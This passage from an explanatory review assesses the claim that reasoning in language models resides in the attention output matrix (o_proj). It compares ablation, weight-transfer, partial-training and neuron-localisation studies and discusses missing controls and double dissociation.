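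Each reinitialised condition needs several random draws, and each targeted ablation needs a random ablation of equal size as a control. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, disabling five random heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K performance by 6.0%, compared with 40.6% for the five most important heads. The gap was much smaller in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. Replacing the most responsive 1% of units with their average activation lowered performance by 7.9%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8%, so without the control most of the drop would have looked like a specific effect.

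**Partial damage to the MLPs.** Since destroying any MLP matrix in all 26 blocks gave level I, the experiment also needs milder versions. One could disable the MLPs in only four blocks, which have as many weights as the attention parts of all 26 blocks, or disable a growing share of neurons. When Qin and colleagues masked 1,000 random neurons in the up_proj matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, perplexity rose only from 18.2 to 20.5, so partial damage should produce effects between those of an intact MLP and a destroyed one.

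Seven conditions, six sets of blocks and 100 prompts give 4,200 replies, or about 840,000 tokens at 200 tokens each. Shao and Wu report that testing a large model on a single dataset usually took about two hours on their eight A100 processors. The main conditions should therefore be feasible on similar equipment, even if recording attention weights slows some of them down.

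## What the damage shows about where conversation and reasoning reside

Shao and Wu conjecture that o_proj is mainly responsible for reasoning and the other modules for conversation. If so, o_proj could serve as a plug-in, and the same model could use one set of o_proj matrices for reasoning and another for a specialist field.

Their dialogue experiment tests only the part about conversation. For reasoning, they rely on three other experiments, in which they compared, combined and retrained models without damaging them.

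### Weight changes after reasoning training

Shao and Wu compared the weights of several Qwen and Llama models with those of DeepSeek's R1-Distill versions, which were trained further on reasoning examples. For each kind of matrix, they measured the total change as the square root of the sum of squared differences. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, o_proj changed at least twice as much as any other kind. It also changed the most at 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the second most at 1.5 billion.

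This measure grows with the number of weights in a matrix. In Qwen2.5-32B, gate_proj has 5.4 times as many weights as o_proj, so a typical o_proj weight must have changed at least 4.6 times as much as a typical gate_proj weight. The comparison with k_proj and v_proj is weaker evidence because they have a fifth as many weights as o_proj, so its total would be 2.2 times theirs even if every weight had changed equally. The fairest comparison is with q_proj, which is the same size as o_proj and changed at most half as much.

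Shao and Wu also divided each weight's change by its original value. The results formed two peaks for o_proj but clustered around zero for all the other matrices.

So o_proj stands out, but it's unclear whether reasoning is the cause. All of these comparisons use DeepSeek's reasoning models. Perhaps o_proj also changes most when a model learns to translate or to write in a new style. A comparison with models trained for other purposes could test this. A large change in weights also doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output.

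### Moving o_proj between models

Shao and Wu next replaced parts of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the corresponding parts of its reasoning version and tested the resulting model, without further training, on the 30 AIME problems from 2024.

| Parts taken from the reasoning model | AIME accuracy | Problems solved | Average reply in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| o_proj | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
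| q_proj, k_proj and v_proj | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLPs | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| All (the reasoning model) | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

With the new o_proj, the model solved almost as many problems as the full reasoning model. But the gain is only four problems, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

The gain also didn't carry over to larger models. At 7 billion parameters, the new o_proj made replies longer but didn't notably improve performance on difficult maths. Shao and Wu suspected a mismatch between the two models' normalisation parameters, but transferring those as well didn't help.

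The failure of the other swaps is weak evidence that those parts aren't involved in reasoning. The model with the new MLPs wrote nonsense, which suggests that the MLPs were incompatible with the rest of the model. They may still be essential to reasoning in the model they came from. Shao and Wu also didn't try q_proj on its own, although it is the same size as o_proj.

### Training only o_proj

For larger models, Shao and Wu trained selected parts on 1,000 reasoning examples and froze the rest. Training didn't work unless they also trained the token vectors at the input (embeddings) and the matrix that computes the token scores (the head), so every version trains these and the normalisation parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 500 maths problems of MATH500 and the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond.

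| Trained parts | Trained parameters | AIME accuracy | AIME problems solved | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.167 | 5 | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Embeddings, head and normalisation | 1.5 billion | 0.200 | 6 | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| The same plus o_proj | 3.2 billion | 0.367 | 11 | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| The same plus all four attention matrices | 5.6 billion | 0.300 | 9 | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| Everything | 32.8 billion | 0.367 | 11 | 90.6% | 59.1% |

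Training o_proj matched full training on AIME with a tenth of the trained parameters, and each step took less than a third as long. This is the strongest of the three results, and it held for the 14-billion-parameter model, which solved eight problems with either method. On GPQA, however, training o_proj brought an improvement of only 3.5 points, compared with 10.6 for full training.

Shao and Wu didn't run a control that trained the same number of weights outside o_proj. They could have trained q_proj alone, or gate_proj in 12 of the 64 blocks, either of which would also come to about 1.7 billion weights. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether o_proj is special or whether training that many weights almost anywhere would work as well.

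The model could already reason before this training. It solved 418 of the 500 MATH500 problems, compared with 445 after training o_proj and 453 after full training. The experiment therefore shows where training can improve an existing ability, which may not be where the ability came from.

### Needed, sufficient or stored

"Reasoning resides in o_proj" could mean that reasoning needs o_proj, that o_proj is sufficient to add reasoning to a model, or that its weights store what the model has learned about reasoning. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

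A model can't write any text without its output head, which produces the token scores. Removing the head would therefore stop the model from answering algebra questions even if the rules of algebra are stored elsewhere.

A part can also be sufficient without being needed. If training q_proj alone improved AIME scores as much as training o_proj alone, either would be sufficient, so neither would be needed. The swapping and training experiments test only whether a part is sufficient in combination with the rest of the model. The improved o_proj still receives its input from the old q_proj, k_proj and v_proj, and the old MLPs process its output.

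A partly frozen model can only store what it learns in the parts that can change. If Shao and Wu had trained q_proj instead of o_proj, anything the model learned would have been in q_proj, so their result can't show that o_proj is the natural place for reasoning.

Destroying a module tests whether an ability needs it. Shao and Wu did this for conversation but report no such test for reasoning.

### Double dissociation and the missing test

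Stroke patients can have severe language impairments while their other abilities remain intact, according to an article on similar language-model experiments from EPFL, a Swiss university. Neuroscientists call this a dissociation. A single dissociation is ambiguous, because language may be harder than the other tasks and fail first. A double dissociation rules out that explanation. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs ability X but not Y, and damage to another part impairs Y but not X.

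For Shao and Wu's conjecture, the evidence from blocks 5 to 30 looks like this:

| Destroyed | Conversation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o_proj | Survives | Not tested |
| MLP matrices | Fails | Impossible to judge from nonsense replies |

Zeroing o_proj in the same blocks and giving the model maths problems it can solve when intact would fill the gap in the first row. If the model still wrote fluently but failed most of the problems, the result would supply the missing half of the argument. If it solved most of them, reasoning would not depend on o_proj in those blocks.

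Failure seems more likely, since other models became much worse at maths without a few important attention heads or without attention in their upper layers. But zeroing v_proj has the same effect as zeroing o_proj, so the test could show only that reasoning needs attention in those blocks. It couldn't confirm the conjecture that reasoning resides in o_proj and conversation in v_proj.

For the second row, one could damage the MLPs less severely and ask for sums with a one-digit answer, which require no fluent text.

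### Which matrices reasoning depends on

The closest existing substitute for the missing test is a partial one. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, damaged different groups of matrices and measured the effect on five reasoning tests. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

```
W = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + σ₃ u₃ v₃ᵀ + …
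```

Each part responds to one direction of the input (v), writes to one direction of the output (u) and has a strength σ. Shihab and colleagues deleted the strongest 1% of these parts in layers 16 to 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. In an attention head with 128 parts, this removes two. The table shows the drop in the model's scores, in percentage points, on school maths (GSM8K), on DROP and on average across all five tests, and the rise in its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

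| Damaged matrices | GSM8K | DROP | Average of five tests | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q_proj and k_proj | 25.1 | 24.1 | 19.4 | 0.10 |
| v_proj and o_proj | 14.7 | 16.5 | 11.6 | 0.08 |
| MLP matrices | 17.2 | 12.0 | 15.3 | 0.14 |
| All of these | 32.4 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 0.22 |
| Random control | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

Damaging any of the three groups did far more harm than the random control, so reasoning in this model depends on all of them. Damaging the group that includes o_proj had the smallest average effect, the opposite of what the conjecture would suggest.

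This doesn't refute the conjecture, because Shihab and colleagues always damaged o_proj together with v_proj, and the strongest 1% of one matrix may matter more than the strongest 1% of another. They conclude that their data don't show q_proj and k_proj to be the most important. Small differences also deserve little weight, because elsewhere the paper gives an average loss of 22.8 points, not 19.4, for what appears to be the same damage to q_proj and k_proj.

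The experiment also indicates how attention contributes to reasoning. After the damage, selected heads put less of their attention on the tokens that mattered for the task, and the model more often assigned a number or intermediate result to the wrong thing. The model also got worse at working out who or what a word refers to in a long text, which takes the same skill outside maths. Its accuracy fell from 73.6% to 61.8%, so the damage was not specific to reasoning, even though perplexity hardly changed.

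Basu and colleagues compressed one kind of matrix at a time throughout GPT-2 Small and ranked the kinds by how much perplexity rose. The first MLP matrix was by far the most sensitive, followed by the queries, the keys, the second MLP matrix, the attention output and the values. The attention output matrix (o_proj) ranked near the bottom, which fits Shao and Wu's finding that fluent text depends little on it, but perplexity can't show whether reasoning does.

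The order of sensitivity also changes with the model and the pruning method. The value matrices were the least sensitive in GPT-2 but the second most sensitive in LLaMA-2. With a better pruning method, which accounts for the size of each weight's input, the queries of GPT-2 Small dropped from second most sensitive to least, and the gap between the most and least sensitive matrices shrank from 46-fold to about 7-fold. A ranking from one model and one kind of damage is therefore a poor guide to what a matrix does in language models generally.

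### Critical layers for maths

Abilities might also be concentrated in certain layers. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested this by zeroing one entire layer at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, lowered accuracy on maths problems by 60% to 80%. On trivia questions, the largest drop was only 10% to 30%, excluding some very early layers without which the models couldn't write coherent text.

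The critical layers were the same in the original models and in versions later trained on instructions, reasoning examples or automatically checked maths problems. One of these versions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, still depended on the same layer as its original model, even though Shao and Wu found that reasoning training had changed its o_proj weights more than any others. This supports the view that such training improves an ability the model already has.

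Nepal and colleagues also removed attention and the MLP separately. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both contributed to the loss. In Llama's layer 18, removing attention had little effect, while removing the MLP did about as much harm as removing the whole layer. So at least some MLPs are essential for maths, whatever they contribute to conversation.

It's less clear that these layers are responsible for reasoning as such. In one problem, Qwen had to work out how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages per minute. Without layer 23, it used the right steps and wrote fluently, but gave 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300, which looks like an arithmetic failure. Maths solutions are also much longer than trivia answers, so a damaged model has more chances to make a decisive mistake.

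Conversation has been harder to locate in particular layers. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) asked Phi-3.5-mini yes-or-no questions about short conversations, such as whether someone had left oranges in the garage. When they zeroed one MLP at a time, accuracy fell for layers 2, 9 and 16 but rose for seven other layers.

Vashistha and colleagues call those seven layers harmful and suspect that they encode misleading shortcuts. Removing them may instead have corrected a bias. The intact model correctly answered 86% of the hand-written questions whose answer was "no" but only 66% of those whose answer was "yes", so a shift towards "yes" could raise accuracy without any better understanding. Either way, a model can sometimes follow a conversation without one of its MLPs, even though Shao and Wu's model couldn't converse without 26 of them.

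### The case for localised abilities

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing its response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) used this contrast to find the units in language models that respond most selectively to language. Disabling them impaired language performance more than disabling an equal number of other units.

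Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that AlKhamissi's team got mixed results when it looked for reasoning units in the same way. A unit can respond strongly to maths without affecting the answer, so *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compares disabling the selected units with disabling random units and the least active ones.

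Han and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They used pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each MLP neuron as follows:

```
importance = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative)
             × sensitivity of the answer to this neuron
```

They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each task, they replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons with those from the other problem in the pair. They then measured how much accuracy dropped on the other tasks.

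| Neurons disabled | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (maths, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation, because damaging the language neurons largely spared reasoning and damaging the formal reasoning neurons largely spared language. Without the language neurons, the models wrote with grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned well, and without the physical reasoning neurons, they wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

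Setting the neurons to zero or to their average value gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on which replacement is used. GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and everything else. This suggests that the finer divisions reflect reasoning and not just differences in the tasks' vocabulary.

Han and colleagues also give a reason to expect specialised neurons. If the same neurons handled several kinds of problem, the signals could interfere, and learning one skill could overwrite another.

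Other studies of language support the same conclusion. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling key grammar neurons in Llama-3 changed the word class in 22% to 59% of cases, compared with less than 5% for random neurons. Roll and colleagues found that damage to the MLPs made text vague or formulaic and made it drift from the prompt. Some damage to gate_proj left only punctuation or repeated function words. Shao and Wu's examples of nonsense, a string of brackets and an endlessly repeated phrase, are similar.

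These results support localisation, but not the division that Shao and Wu propose. Han and colleagues disabled only neurons in the MLPs, so MLPs contain neurons that matter specifically for reasoning. The language tasks tested grammar and word meaning, which are only part of conversation.

### The case for distributed abilities

In Han and colleagues' study, the most important neurons for tasks of the same kind overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. Two reasoning tasks therefore rely mostly on different neurons. "Reasoning" may be a label for many separate skills that a model does not carry out in any single place.

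Attention heads show a similar pattern. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares the heads whose disruption makes a model's text resemble aphasic speech in two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. For one type of aphasia in Llama-2-13B-chat, 101 heads mattered in one task and 87 in the other. The tasks shared 28 heads, about five times as many as expected by chance, but most of these heads mattered in only one task. In Pythia-1B, the tasks shared no heads for two of the three types of aphasia.

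The parts also work together. If the three kinds of damage in Shihab and colleagues' experiment had independent effects, their average losses would add up to 46 points, but the loss from damaging everything at once was only 27. A plausible reason is that a single solution needs all three parts. Attention has to find the right number and pass it on before an MLP can use it, so damage at any step can spoil the same answer. If so, it makes little sense to look for a single matrix that does the reasoning.

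Self-repair is a further complication, since it may have helped Shao and Wu's model to converse without o_proj in 26 blocks.

However, an ability can involve many parts without depending on all of them equally. In both studies, damaging randomly chosen neurons or directions did little harm, so it matters which ones are damaged.

The two cases are compatible if specialised neurons are scattered through the same matrices, as Han and colleagues found. The important neurons for all four kinds of task were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with language neurons in the early layers as well. In a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B, the top 0.1% is about 1,770 neurons. Shao and Wu disabled about 719,000 by destroying an MLP matrix in 26 blocks, probably including many that matter for language and many that matter for reasoning. An ablation that coarse can't separate the two abilities, even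 if they depend on different neurons.
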